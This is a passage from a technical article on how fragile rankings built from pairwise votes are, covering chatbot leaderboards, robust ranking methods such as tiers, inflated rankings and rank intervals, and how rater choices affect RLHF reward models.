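Arena also publishes ranks based on confidence intervals, in which models with overlapping intervals can share a place. Under these ranks, it took 29 dropped votes instead of two to change the set of models in first place on Chatbot Arena. But a few votes can still decide whether two intervals overlap.

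These figures all count votes rather than voters. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* that a more recent public set of Arena votes does not identify the voters, so nobody can tell how many votes came from the same person. Anyone who has rater identities should add up the influence of each rater's votes and drop all of a rater's votes together, for the same reasons that apply to random tests.

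### Why MT-bench looked more robust

MT-bench was the only language model benchmark that passed the check at the 1% level. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it uses expert annotators and carefully designed questions, while the others rely on prompts and votes from the public. Both may help, but the data are also consistent with simpler explanations.

The percentages depend on the number of models. MT-bench has only six, so the average model takes part in a third of the votes, or about 1,120. Chatbot Arena has 64, so the average model takes part in 3% of the votes, or about 1,800. The 92 decisive votes on MT-bench are about 8% of an average model's votes, and the two on Chatbot Arena are about 0.1%. This difference is still large, at about 70-fold, but the difference as a share of all votes is nearly 800-fold.

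With 64 models, the leader is also more likely to have a close rival. Huang and colleagues tested this by removing the second-placed model from the Chatbot Arena data, after which it took 38 dropped votes to change the leader. When they removed the models in second to fifth place, it took 63. That is about 3.5% of an average model's votes, so most of the contrast with MT-bench disappears once the close rivals are gone. (The leader probably had more votes than average, which would make the true share somewhat lower.)

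MT-bench also passed at the 1% level when a language model did the judging instead of human experts, which further weakens the explanation based on experts. The questions could still matter, since both versions use the same MT-bench questions. Separating these explanations would require expert and public votes on the same models and prompts.

The 1% threshold favors small data sets. Six matches decide first place in the tennis ranking, but it still passes because 1% of its 278 matches is fewer than three. A report should therefore give the number of decisive votes and the number of votes per item, not just a percentage of the total.

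### Flipped votes, added votes and missing models

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the check to flipped and added votes. They reused most of the same data sets and allowed changes to up to 5% of the votes. The table shows how many changes their search needed to replace the top model.

| Data set | Dropped votes | Flipped votes | Added votes |
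|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, language model | 9 | 6 | 22 |
| Vision Arena | 50 | 25 | None found |
| WebDev Arena | 179 | 12 | None found |
| MT-bench, people | 92 | 46 | None found |

The added votes in this table always went to the model with the higher score, and the search chose only which models to compare. Nine such comparisons were enough to change the leader on Chatbot Arena, so whoever decides which pairs the raters see can influence a close ranking without tampering with any results.

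A failed search for a small decisive set of votes proves little, because the search may have missed one. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found decisive sets of five dropped votes on Chatbot Arena, 50 on Vision Arena and 179 on WebDev Arena, but Huang and colleagues had already found sets of two, 28 and 18 on the same data sets. Each number is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest decisive set. The 179 looks doubtful as a minimum even without the earlier result, because dropping took about twice as many votes as flipping on the other data sets but 15 times as many on WebDev Arena.

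Changing first place is also much easier than changing the whole list. On Chatbot Arena, flipping 30 votes chosen to change the ranking the most lowered the Kendall correlation with the original ranking to about 0.985, which means about 15 of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 models changed order. The WebDev Arena ranking was much less stable. Flipping 30 votes, or 0.3% of the total, lowered the correlation to about 0.65, which means more than a sixth of the pairs changed order.

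Oyarhoseini and colleagues also used a stricter test, in which a model counts as having overtaken another only if its whole confidence interval lies above the other's. Meeting this test took 13 times as many changes on average. For the closest boundary on Chatbot Arena, between 22nd and 23rd place, the number of votes that had to be dropped rose from two to 19.

Removing a model can change a ranking more than removing scattered votes. Removing the most influential model on Chatbot Arena, along with its 6.2% of the votes, changed the positions of 28 of the remaining models, one of them by ten places. A model can therefore rise or fall on a leaderboard because the site has retired a different one.

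### Do newer leaderboards have the same problem?

The language models in these data sets are mostly from the GPT-4 period, and Oyarhoseini and colleagues did not test newer ones. The exact counts therefore do not apply to current leaderboards, but the link between close scores and small decisive sets should carry over.

Close scores are still common. Moondra and colleagues report that only 50 points separated the top 50 models on Arena's website in May 2026, so many neighboring models must have been almost tied. On a scale where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, the first model would beat the fiftieth about 57% of the time. (The paper gives 53%, which would fit a scale based on e instead of 10.)

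*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated manipulation on a later Arena data set with 55 models and about 100,000 votes. The attacker knew which model wrote each answer, always voted for a chosen model when it appeared, and otherwise voted for the weaker of the two. Many models rose two or three places with fewer than 2,000 of these votes. Models just below a tight cluster of scores were the easiest to move.

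Fleisig and colleagues also found that the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the data set. Arena's text leaderboard now has more than five million votes, so an attack on the same scale could take up to 100,000. That makes fraud harder, but a much smaller number may be enough to change the order of models that are nearly tied.

A worst-case test is often more informative if it changes only votes that there is reason to doubt. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) took this approach when comparing four newer models on proposing research ideas. Each of the six pairs of models had 200 comparisons, and 250 of the 1,200 results were order-sensitive, which appears to mean that the verdict depended on which answer came first. The test gave all 250 to the lower-ranked model in each pair.

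This reversed two close pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overtook GPT-5.2 by 110 to 90, and DeepSeek-V3.2 overtook GLM-5 by 107 to 93. The other four majorities remained, with margins of at least 86, so GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed ahead of the other two models. Anyone with a record of doubtful votes can repeat this calculation for Copeland by moving those votes to the losing side of each pair and recounting the majorities.

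## Reporting only what is stable: tiers, sets of rankings and rank intervals

When a few raters leave and the ranking changes, usually only some pairs of items are in doubt, but a total order doesn't distinguish these from the settled pairs. Several methods leave the order of the doubtful pairs open. They differ in what they require before ranking one item above another, and in how many of these pairwise rankings remain after the data change.

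### Tiers that limit how many raters are overruled

A *tiered ranking* sorts items into groups and makes no claim about the order inside a group. Every pair inside a group is an *abstention*. Kadekodi and colleagues build such rankings with a method they call selective aggregation. The user chooses τ, the largest share of raters that any reported comparison may overrule, which must be below one half. Raters who are indifferent between two items count as overruled, because they support neither order. The method has four steps:

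1. For every ordered pair of items i and j, count the raters who consider i at least as good as j.
2. If they are more than a share τ of the panel, draw an arc from i to j. The arc means that j cannot rank above i without overruling too many raters.
3. Wherever the arcs lead from an item through others and back again, put all of those items in one tier.
4. Sort the tiers so that every arc between two tiers points downward.

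Kadekodi and colleagues prove that this gives the only tiered ranking that orders as many pairs as possible within the limit. On the 52-rater panel, the three majorities form a cycle, so A, B and C share one tier at every permitted τ. Both the cycle and the single tier remain after the three raters leave. Borda and Kemeny inverted two of the three pairs on this panel, but a selective ranking inverts none because it doesn't order them.

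Tiers can also hide a clear preference. In the five-rater example from the first section, four raters prefer A to C, three prefer A to B, and three prefer B to C. With τ at one fifth, the method can place one item above another only if at most one rater disagrees, so B must share a tier with both A and C. All three items therefore end up in one tier, even though only one rater disagrees with placing A above C. With τ at two fifths, the method returns the full order A, B, C.

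Users don't have to guess τ in advance, because the result changes only at shares that occur in the data and software can quickly list every possible tiered ranking. If one item beats every other by a strict majority, it is alone in the top tier once τ reaches the largest share of raters who do not prefer it in any single comparison. This share, 40% for A in the five-rater example, is a useful measure of how contested a winner is. If no item beats all the others, the top tier always contains at least two items.

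### What the tiers guarantee

The method treats a missing preference as indifference, so it counts against both possible orders. A later answer from the rater can remove an arc but cannot add one. Completing the data can therefore split a tier but never reverse or withdraw a reported comparison.

A new item adds arcs only between itself and the old items. These arcs can complete a cycle and merge tiers, but they cannot reverse the order of two old items or separate two that shared a tier. Under Borda, by contrast, a third item can reverse the order of the other two. The drawback of tiers is that a new item can remove even a unanimous preference from the ranking. In an example from Kadekodi and colleagues, two raters both prefer A to B. When a new item is added that one rater considers equal to A and the other considers equal to B, all three items fall into one tier.

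A short calculation shows how hard a reported comparison is to reverse. To put A above B, the method needs at least a share 1 − τ of raters who strictly prefer A. To put B above A, it needs the same share on the other side. So

share of raters who must change sides on this pair ≥ 1 − 2τ.

With τ at one fifth, A must lead B by at least 60% of the panel. At two fifths the minimum lead is only 20%, and just below one half it can be a couple of votes. Kadekodi and colleagues suggest that a comparison would survive changes to a share τ of the preferences, but this is too generous at high settings. At two fifths, for example, changing one vote in five reverses a 3–2 split. A lower τ gives fewer but safer comparisons. At any setting, votes on other pairs can put A and B in the same tier but cannot reverse their order.

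### Why the inversion rate was zero

In the random tests described earlier, selective rankings had an inversion rate of 0.0% on all five data sets. For dropped preferences, this result was guaranteed, because dropping a preference can only add arcs, and added arcs can only merge tiers. Those tests could show only how many comparisons would survive.

The table shows the rankings at the highest τ, which contain the most claims. The last column gives the share of those claims that became abstentions after a 10% drop.

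| Data set | τ | Tiers | Items in top tier | Pairs left unordered | Claims lost after the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA coaches | 0.49 | 4 | 1 | 28.6% | 40% |
| *Survivor* seasons | 0.33 | 5 | 1 | 42.5% | 100% |
| Law schools | 0.40 | 15 | 2 | 4.2% | 100% |
| Computer science departments | 0.40 | 3 | 1 | 95.5% | 100% |
| Sushi | 0.4998 | 10 | 1 | 0.0% | 100% |

On four of the five data sets, the method no longer ranked any item above another. For the sushi ranking at that τ, slightly more than half of all 5,000 people must state a preference for the higher item. After a 10% drop, a pair meets this condition only if the higher item originally had at least 55.6% support. The average was 57.4%, so many pairs fell short. Each pair that falls short also merges every tier between its two items, and a few overlapping merges are enough to put the whole list in one tier.

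The law-school figure looks too high to describe a typical run. With τ at one fifth, the same test left 35% of all pairs in order. Raising τ can only split tiers further, so at least 35% should have stayed in order at two fifths, but the reported figure implies that none did. The *Survivor* figures have the same problem. Kadekodi and colleagues do not state how they summarized the 100 runs for this measure, so the 100% may describe the worst run. The appendix also lists a total collapse of the sushi ranking after 10% of the preferences were flipped. This is hard to explain because random flips reduce each lead by only about a fifth.

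Kadekodi and colleagues defend the caution as intentional. If every claim disappears, the reader learns that the missing answers could have overturned any of them. This warning is reasonable when the absent raters may differ from the rest, but excessive when a computer removed the preferences at random, because the remaining votes are then representative of the lost ones.

They also concede that the method is impractical when each rater judges only a few pairs, because a comparison needs a stated preference from more than half of the whole panel. On a site such as Arena, where a visitor may vote on a single pair of models, the method would put every model in the same tier. One could instead count dissent only among the raters who answered, much as Kadekodi and colleagues do when they apply the method to toxicity labels. This keeps more comparisons but loses the guarantee about missing preferences,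 and τ no longer has its original meaning.

### Returning every order that a small change could produce

Liang and colleagues start from the scores instead of the raters. Their *inflated* rankings contain the usual order plus every order that the scores come close to supporting. The user sets a distance ε, which should be larger than the change in the whole list of scores when one data point is removed. The method builds orders from the top down. At each position, it allows any remaining item that could take a clear lead over the others if the scores moved by less than ε.

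For two items, this reduces to a simple condition:

B may appear above A only if A's score − B's score < ε/√2.

Suppose three items have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. With ε = 1, the cutoff is about 0.71, so the first two items can swap places, and so can the last two, but the third cannot pass the first. The method returns three orders: 1, 2, 3; 2, 1, 3; and 1, 3, 2.

Average Borda scores on the 52-rater panel are 1.04 for A, 1.02 for B and 0.94 for C. Removing any one rater moves this list of scores by less than 0.03, so ε can be 0.03 and the cutoff is about 0.021. Only A and B differ by less than the cutoff, so the method returns two orders: A, B, C; and B, A, C. After the three raters leave, the same ε gives three orders: B, C, A; B, A, C; and C, B, A. Both sets contain B, A, C, although the method guarantees a shared order only when one rater leaves.

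The theorem behind that guarantee makes no assumptions about how the data arose. If at most a share δ of single removals move the scores by ε or more, then for all but a share δ of removals, the sets of orders before and after the removal have at least one order in common. The version for a shortlist, called the *inflated top-k*, returns k or more items, and the lists before and after a removal share at least k of them. Liang and colleagues also prove that no method with the same guarantee can return exactly k items more often, as long as it treats all items alike and always includes the usual top k.

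### The Netflix test

To test the shortlist version, Liang and colleagues used ratings of 17,770 films by about 480,000 Netflix customers. In each of 100 trials, they sampled 1,000 customers, ranked the films by a slightly adjusted average rating, and then removed each customer in turn. The table shows how often removing one customer changed the ordinary top-k list, and how often it left the old and new inflated lists with fewer than k films in common.

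| k | Ordinary list: average (worst trial) | Inflated list: average (worst trial) | Average length of inflated list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2% (53.5%) | 0.4% (2.1%) | 5.3 |
| 10 | 8.3% (65.6%) | 0.6% (3.0%) | 10.8 |
| 20 | 12.1% (85.3%) | 0.9% (3.8%) | 21.2 |
| 50 | 26.7% (89.4%) | 1.4% (8.0%) | 52.3 |
| 100 | 39.3% (91.5%) | 1.2% (6.3%) | 103.2 |

Adding little more than one film to a top-20 list reduced the failure rate from 12% to under 1%. In the worst trial, removing any one of 853 of the 1,000 customers would have changed the ordinary list.

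One reason the improvement looks smaller on inspection is that the two columns count different events. Liang and colleagues also measured the Jaccard similarity between the lists before and after a removal, which is the number of films on both lists divided by the number on either. The averages were almost the same, at 0.988 for the ordinary top 20 and 0.991 for the inflated one. Most changes to the ordinary list must have replaced a single film. The inflated list probably changed in about a fifth of removals, if it usually gained or lost one film at a time. Those changes didn't violate its guarantee, because at least 20 films stayed on the list.

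The second is that the low failure rates are an experimental finding about these films, which the theorem does not explain. Liang and colleagues set ε to 0.01, but removing one customer can easily move the scores by more. If a customer rated 100 films, each with 250 ratings in the sample, and was one star away from the average each time, removing that customer changes each score by 0.004, for a total distance of 0.04. An ε large enough for the theorem to apply would give a longer list.

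A smaller test of full rankings gave similar results. Liang and colleagues ranked five variables by their estimated effect in simulated data sets of 50 points. Removing one point changed the ordinary ranking 17.6% of the time. The inflated sets, which held 1.8 rankings on average, had no ranking in common 1.6% of the time.

The protection covers only one data point, which is a small part of a large panel. If each voter names a single favorite, a lead of one vote is enough for the method to report a definite order. Anyone worried about losing ten raters needs an ε that covers the loss of all ten.

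### Merging items that are nearly equal

Ranking the items first and then tying neighbors whose majority is close to even may not give a unique result, because being nearly equal is not transitive. In a four-item example from Goibert and colleagues, the Kemeny order is A, B, C, D. B beats C with 52% of the preferences, and C beats D with 51%, but B beats D with 70%. If a tie requires a split no wider than 60–40, B can be tied with C, or C with D, but all three cannot be tied together.

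Two algorithms choose ties differently. *Naive Merge* joins the closest pair first, so it ties C and D, and a looser threshold can only enlarge that group. *Downward Merge*, which Goibert and colleagues recommend, ties the pair with the most uneven split that the threshold allows, along with everything ranked between them. With a threshold of one percentage point from an even split, it ties C and D, but with two points it ties B and C instead and ranks C above D again. Downward Merge can produce tiered rankings that Naive Merge cannot, but a slightly looser threshold can make it rank items that it had previously tied.

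Goibert and colleagues tested Downward Merge on collections of rankings of four items. When two neighboring items were almost tied, an attacker had to alter far more of the data to change the merged ranking than to change the Kemeny order, and the merged ranking fitted the raters almost as well. Randomly generated collections gave similar results. Merging made no difference when nearly all the rankings were identical, or when all possible rankings were almost equally common. Their measure of damage ignores an attack that only breaks a tie, which favors rankings with ties. At the loosest merging threshold, all the items are tied in one group, which no attack can change.

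Merging nearly tied items does not help with majority cycles. In the 52-rater panel, every majority is at least 63%, so a threshold of five points merges nothing. The method returns A, B, C before the three raters leave and B, C, A afterwards, as Kemeny does. The near-tie is between these two complete orders, and a method that checks one pair of items at a time cannot detect it.

### From gaps between scores to a range of ranks

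Rank intervals answer a question about people who were not on the panel: where would an item rank if everyone in the population had taken part? The usual construction works with the gaps between scores:

1. Estimate the gap between every pair of items, and calculate its standard error with whole raters as the unit.
2. Put an interval around each gap, wide enough that all the intervals are correct together with 95% probability.
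3. Treat a pair as settled if its interval does not include zero.
4. For each item, count the items that are settled above it and below it. Its best possible rank is one plus the number above, and its worst is the total number of items minus the number below.

Suppose one of ten items has two others settled above it and five below. Its rank is then between 3 and 5. If all the gap intervals are correct, all the rank ranges are correct too.

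Intervals around the separate scores are a poor substitute. If two independent scores each have a standard error of 1 and differ by 3, their 95% intervals overlap. But the difference has a standard error of 1.41, so it is more than two standard errors from zero, and a test of that one pair would find it significant at the 5% level. Step 2 also widens the intervals. With a simple correction for all 45 pairs of ten items, each interval extends 3.26 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96.

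*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) applied this approach to ten models from a data set of about 140,000 Arena votes. It used a Bradley–Terry model in which each language model's score depends on the type of prompt. For creative writing, DeepSeek-R1 came first with a range of 1 to 7, and six of the ten models had ranges that included first place. Qwen-Max came sixth, but its range of 1 to 10 covered every possible rank.

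Avelar Menendez and colleagues calculated a range of ranks for each of ten models in each of ten categories. Grok-4 came first on prompts that call for specific answers, with a range of 1 to 1, but this result is less certain than it looks. The 100 ranges were calculated separately, so if each has a 5% chance of being wrong, about five may be. Picking out the most striking one afterwards makes an error more likely. They also split conversations with several turns into separate votes and treated them as independent. If one visitor's votes tend to agree, the true ranges are wider.

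### Ties, repeated looks and new tasks

Counting how often an item lands on each rank in an ordinary bootstrap is easier but less reliable. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) compares this shortcut with intervals built from pairwise tests, using simulated models whose true ranks were known. When no models were tied, the bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time. When some were tied, the figure fell to 66%, while the intervals from pairwise tests stayed at 98%. Hall and Miller identified the same weakness for close items.

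*SOTA or Luck?* uses their remedy of drawing smaller resamples. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two entries tied for first place with 79.2%, and each had an 80% rank interval of 1 to 6. The paper groups neighboring models into a tier as long as all their intervals have a rank in common. This put 13 of the 173 models in the top tier, or 29 with 99% intervals. These resamples redraw tasks, so they do not show what different raters would have preferred.

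Checking an interval repeatedly can also make it unreliable. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models on 2,000 test items and recalculated the ranks 200 times as results came in. Intervals with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false claim in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the statistical test. The same intervals were wrong in less than 4% of runs when calculated only once, at a time chosen in advance.

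Their alternative starts with every possible ordering, eliminates some, and reports only what the remaining ones agree on. For each pair, an imaginary gambler bets that one model will outscore the other, and the bets are fair or unfavorable if that model is not better. The method eliminates an ordering when the gamblers who bet against it have, on average, multiplied their money by 20. In the simulation, it made a false claim in 1.6% of runs.

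The method is slow to settle pairs. Khosravi and Huo followed the 20 best models on six real benchmarks. Halfway through, the method had settled between 0% and 50% of the pairs that the full benchmark separates, and by the end it had settled 82% to 99%. It requires every model to answer the same items, so it does not cover pairwise votes. For those, Khosravi and Huo point to a separate method by Gu and colleagues.

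For leaderboards that combine several tasks, Neuhof and Benjamini distinguish *confidence* intervals from *prediction* intervals. A confidence interval covers a model's true rank on a task already in the benchmark. A prediction interval covers its rank on a new task of the same kind, and is wider for a model whose rank varies a lot between tasks. What a prediction interval guarantees depends on the chosen level of certainty. In their demonstration with 44 models and 51 data sets, the settings guarantee only that the interval contains the rank on a new data set at least 45% of the time.

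### Different claims about the same raters

The 52-rater panel shows how differently these methods respond to the same data.

| Method | All 52 raters | After three leave | What "A above B" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective tiers, any τ | One tier | One tier | At most a share τ of the raters fail to prefer A |
| Inflated Borda ranking, ε = 0.03 | A, B, C or B, A, C | B, C, A or B, A, C or C, B, A | If every listed order agrees: removing one rater cannot leave only orders with B above A |
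| Kemeny with Downward Merge, five points | A, B, C | B, C, A | Kemeny ranks A higher, and the merging rule did not tie them |
| 95% rank intervals for Borda | 1 to 3 for every item | 1 to 3 for every item | A would score higher in the whole population |

The rank intervals are as wide as possible because the gaps between Borda totals are at most five points, with standard errors of about ten. The inflated ranking on all 52 raters looks much more informative. Both of its orders put C last, even though 33 of the 52 raters prefer C to A. C would stay last if any one rater left, but the inflated ranking doesn't show how many raters object to that position.

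On other panels, the methods disagree in the opposite direction. In the earlier example of 10,000 raters who split 55–45 on every pair, rank intervals determine every position, but selective aggregation with τ at 40% puts everything in one tier because every comparison would overrule 45% of the raters. Both results are correct. If five raters agree unanimously, selective aggregation returns a full order even with τ at zero. But a 5–0 vote is not enough for 95% confidence about a single pair in a two-sided test, so rank intervals would leave the order of every pair undecided.

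### Which method suits which decision

**When one winner is required**, as for a job or a prize, an abstention does not settle the choice. The organisers should choose the rule and the tie-break before seeing the data, and publish the winner with the smallest τ at which it stands alone in the top tier. If it never stands alone there, no item beats all the others by a majority, and Kadekodi and colleagues suggest treating this as a reason for further discussion. When the raters are a sample, the organisers should also list every item whose rank interval includes first place. If there are several, price, another criterion or a lottery is a better way to choose among them than a tiny difference in score.

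If a shortlist is enough and it can grow by an item or two, the inflated top-k is an easy way to protect it against the loss of a single rater. If the raters stand for a larger population, rank intervals divide the candidates into three groups: those certain to be in the top k, those certain to be outside it, and the undecided. Further reviews can then go only to the undecided group. Khosravi and Huo used this idea to find the top three of 395 models on the MMLU benchmark with only 6.2% of the full evaluation.

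Selective tiers may not offer a list of the length a decision needs. In the law-school ranking, the top tier holds 12 schools when τ is one fifth and two when it is two fifths. A committee that can fund three proposals could face the same jump. Kadekodi and colleagues suggest that the committee might fund fewer proposals or find a larger budget instead of picking a third arbitrarily.

When raters truly disagree, adding more of them narrows the rank intervals but does not create agreement. Selective tiers suit this case better, preferably published for several values of τ so that readers can see which comparisons depend on overruling a large minority. Because τ limits disagreement on each comparison separately, the same raters may be overruled every time. With τ at 20%, one fifth of the panel could disagree with every claim in the ranking. Counting how often each rater, or each known group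 of raters, is overruled would show whether this is happening.

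## Checking a reward signal built from rater preferences

Chatbot developers also aggregate preferences, but they usually turn them into a score for training a language model instead of a list for people to read. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare responses to the same prompt, and their choices affect how the model answers prompts that none of them saw. Changing the raters can therefore change the model's behavior without anyone seeing a ranking change.

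### How comparisons become behavior

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual steps:

1. The developer trains a language model on examples of good answers. This version serves as the *reference model*.
2. Raters see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one.
3. The developer fits a *reward model*, which gives every response a number, its *reward*. The fit normally uses the Bradley–Terry model, as Arena's leaderboard does, so a larger reward gap predicts a clearer majority.
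4. Further training makes high-reward responses more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Without it, training can find responses that score well but that people dislike. The strength of the penalty is a number, β. If training finds the best possible balance between reward and penalty, then

probability of a response ∝ its probability under the reference model × exp(reward/β).

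A small β means a weak penalty, so the model concentrates on the responses with the highest rewards.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a reward model. It relies on the same Bradley–Terry assumption and penalty, so the choice of raters matters here too.

### The fitted reward follows the Borda order

When raters disagree, fitting a reward model also aggregates their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry reward ranks responses by their Borda scores, defined here as each response's average share of votes against the other responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a more general version and trace the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

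The best-fitting rewards rank responses in the same order as their Borda scores. If a response wins more often than the model predicts, raising its reward improves the fit, so at the best fit each response's predicted average share of votes equals its actual average share. A response with a higher reward always has a higher predicted share, and therefore a higher Borda score.

The result holds under these conditions:

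- The vote shares for all pairs are known, as they would be with unlimited data.
- The model can give each response any reward, independently of the others.
- The pairs come from random draws. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that all pairs are equally likely. In the version by Halpern and colleagues, some responses can appear more often than others, and they then count for more in everyone's Borda score.
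- The best rewards are finite. A response that wins every vote would get an infinite reward, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards.

Real reward models meet these conditions only roughly. Raters never see most pairs of responses, and a neural network scoring millions of texts cannot set each reward independently. Reward models therefore tend towards the Borda order, but a particular model may depart from it.

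The 52-rater panel meets the conditions if A, B and C are three responses to one prompt and every rater compares every pair. The fitted rewards are about 0.051 for A, 0.026 for B and −0.077 for C, which is the Borda order. Only the gaps between rewards matter, so they are set here to add up to zero. The model matches each response's average win rate exactly but fits the individual pairs badly. It predicts that 51% of raters prefer A to B and 53% prefer A to C, but the actual shares are 67% and 37%. No set of rewards can represent a majority cycle, so the fit spreads the error over all three pairs.

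The rewards also depend on which responses the raters had to choose from. If A and B were the only responses, the reward gap between them would be ln(35/17), or 0.72, in favor of A. Adding C shrinks the gap to 0.026.

Adding a near-copy of an existing response can reverse the order. Suppose the developer adds a paraphrase of C, and raters treat it exactly like C and split evenly between the two. B's reward is now about 0.21, both versions of C get −0.06, and A gets −0.10. A has dropped from first to last, although no rater left or changed a vote. Halpern and colleagues expect near-copies to be common because the responses come from a language model, which often phrases the same answer in several ways. The number of versions of an answer in the data depends largely on which responses happen to be sampled.

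### A small change in reward can become a large change in behavior

When three raters who ranked A first leave the 52-rater panel, the fitted rewards change to about −0.027 for A, 0.027 for B and 0.000 for C. No reward moves by more than 0.08. The effect on the trained model depends on β. The table assumes the reference model gives each response a probability of one third.

| β | A, B, C with all 52 raters | A, B, C after three leave |
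|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35%, 34%, 31% | 32%, 34%, 33% |
| 0.1 | 49%, 38%, 14% | 25%, 43%, 33% |
| 0.01 | 93%, 7%, 0% | 0.4%, 93%, 6% |

With β at 1, a user would hardly notice the difference. With β at 0.01, the model almost always gives answer A before the three raters leave and almost never afterwards. Halpern and colleagues make the same point in general terms: errors that look minor in the reward can grow during training. (They use β for the inverse of the quantity here, so a large β in their formulas means a weak penalty. Liu and colleagues call it τ.)

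Rewards have no fixed scale, so the values of β in the table do not carry over to other systems. Multiplying all the rewards and β by ten changes nothing. It is more useful to compare β with the uncertainty in a reward gap. An increase of d in the gap between two responses multiplies their odds by exp(d/β). On the full panel, the gap between A and B is 0.026, with a standard error of about 0.26 from the bootstrap calculation used earlier for Borda. A shift of one standard error multiplies the odds by 1.3 when β is 1, by about 13 when β is 0.1, and by more than 100 billion when β is 0.01. If β is much smaller than the standard error of a typical gap, training can make one response near-certain just because of who happened to be on the panel.

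Some developers leave the language model as it is and use *best-of-N* sampling instead. The model writes N responses to a prompt, and the user sees the one with the highest reward. A larger N has much the same effect as a smaller β, because it makes the top-scoring response more likely to appear. With four samples in the example, the user sees A 80% of the time before the three raters leave and 1% of the time afterwards. With 16 samples, those figures are 99.8% and nearly zero.

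Best-of-N is in one way more sensitive than training with a penalty because it uses only the order of the rewards, so a lead of 0.0001 counts as much as a lead of 10. Liu and colleagues add that a larger N makes it easier to find responses that exploit mistakes in the reward model.

### What majority labels throw away

Instability can also arise before anyone fits a reward. Many developers ask several raters about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues list several well-known systems that do this, and *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a survey of social choice in AI, describes a single label as the more common approach. A 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote produce the same label, although one changed vote would have reversed the 3–2 result.

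Majority labels also exaggerate mild preferences. Suppose that on each of many similar prompts, 60% of the population prefers one kind of response, and five newly drawn raters judge each prompt. The table shows what a reward model would learn if it could not tell these prompts apart and so fitted the average of their labels.

| Labels used for training | Labels that favor the popular response | Fitted reward gap |
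|---|---|---|
| All five votes | 60% | 0.41 |
| The majority's choice | 68% | 0.77 |
| The majority's choice, 4–1 and 5–0 votes only | 79% | 1.35 |

Using the majority's choice as the label almost doubles the reward gap, which for these responses has the same effect as almost halving β. Larger panels get fewer labels wrong, but they make the reward model overstate the strength of the preference even more. With 25 raters per prompt, the majority favors the popular response 85% of the time, and the gap grows to 1.70.

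The last row of the table shows a simple form of abstention, which leaves out the 3–2 votes. This removes the labels that are easiest to reverse, but in this example it also discards 58% of the prompts and makes the remaining raters look more united than the population. Abstaining works better when raters nearly agree on some prompts and split evenly on others, because it then removes mostly the contested prompts.

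According to Halpern and colleagues, a Bradley–Terry fit to majority labels ranks responses by Copeland score instead of Borda score. On the 52-rater panel, Copeland ties all three responses before and after the three raters leave. The three responses therefore get equal rewards, and the trained model would keep the reference model's response probabilities at any β.

A developer can easily keep the vote shares by entering each rater's vote as a separate comparison, so a 3–2 vote becomes three comparisons one way and two the other. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes three further ways to do this for ordinary classifiers: training on the whole distribution of votes, cycling through the individual votes on successive passes over the data, or drawing one label at random in each pass. The first and last have the same objective on average. Vote shares from five raters are still noisy,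 but keeping them gives a narrow vote less effect than a unanimous one.

Ratings have a similar problem. HelpSteer2, a public data set used to train reward models, gives each response the average score from three raters. *Poolwise* (2026) puts the reliability of these averages at 0.73, which is the expected correlation between averages from two separate groups of three raters. If the scores were roughly normal, two such groups would order about 24% of randomly chosen pairs of responses differently. Two single raters, with a reliability of 0.48, would order 34% differently. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take about ten raters per response, by the formula that links the other two reliabilities.

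These estimates depend on which raters are included. When *Poolwise* used only the three raters whose scores the data set kept for each response, the reliability of a single rater rose from 0.48 to 0.78. A developer who discards some ratings before measuring agreement may therefore overestimate it.

### Why wrong labels sometimes do little harm

Some evidence points the other way. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studied language models that learn from questions with checkable answers. Training rewarded the answer the model gave most often instead of the correct one. For a single question, the resulting update often pointed in a different direction from the update based on correct answers, with an average cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.6 (identical directions would give 1). When summed over many questions, the two updates were almost parallel for all five models tested.

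In one model's first training batch, the most common answer to 76 questions was wrong. The update still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of them, because a question's own label hardly affects what the model learns about that question. On most of the models, the label accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in output, and the other questions in the batch accounted for the rest.

A reward model also applies what it learns from one prompt to others, so a few reversed labels from small panels may do little damage if they are scattered. But if too many raters share a preference, such as for long answers, their errors will all favor it, and adding more prompts from the same panel will not cancel them. The study's votes came from samples of a model's own answers, not from people, and its questions had correct answers to compare with.

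### Experiments with different raters and labels

Kadekodi and colleagues tested whether selective aggregation, their tiered method, produces better training labels. They used DICES, a data set in which 123 people labeled 350 chatbot conversations as toxic, benign or unsure. They picked five people at random, combined their labels in several ways, and trained a small text classifier on each resulting set of labels. They then compared the classifiers' predictions with the individual labels of the other 118 people.

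A classifier's error for each person was the average of its false positive and false negative rates, judged against that person's own labels of which conversations were toxic. Guessing gives an error of 50%. The classifier trained on selective labels had an average error of 39.9% across the 118 people, compared with 44.5% for the one trained on Borda labels. Its error was 40% or less for about 60% of these people, compared with about 20% for each of the classifiers trained on Borda and majority labels.

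The improvement is promising, but it is uncertain how far it would carry over to other panels or to RLHF:

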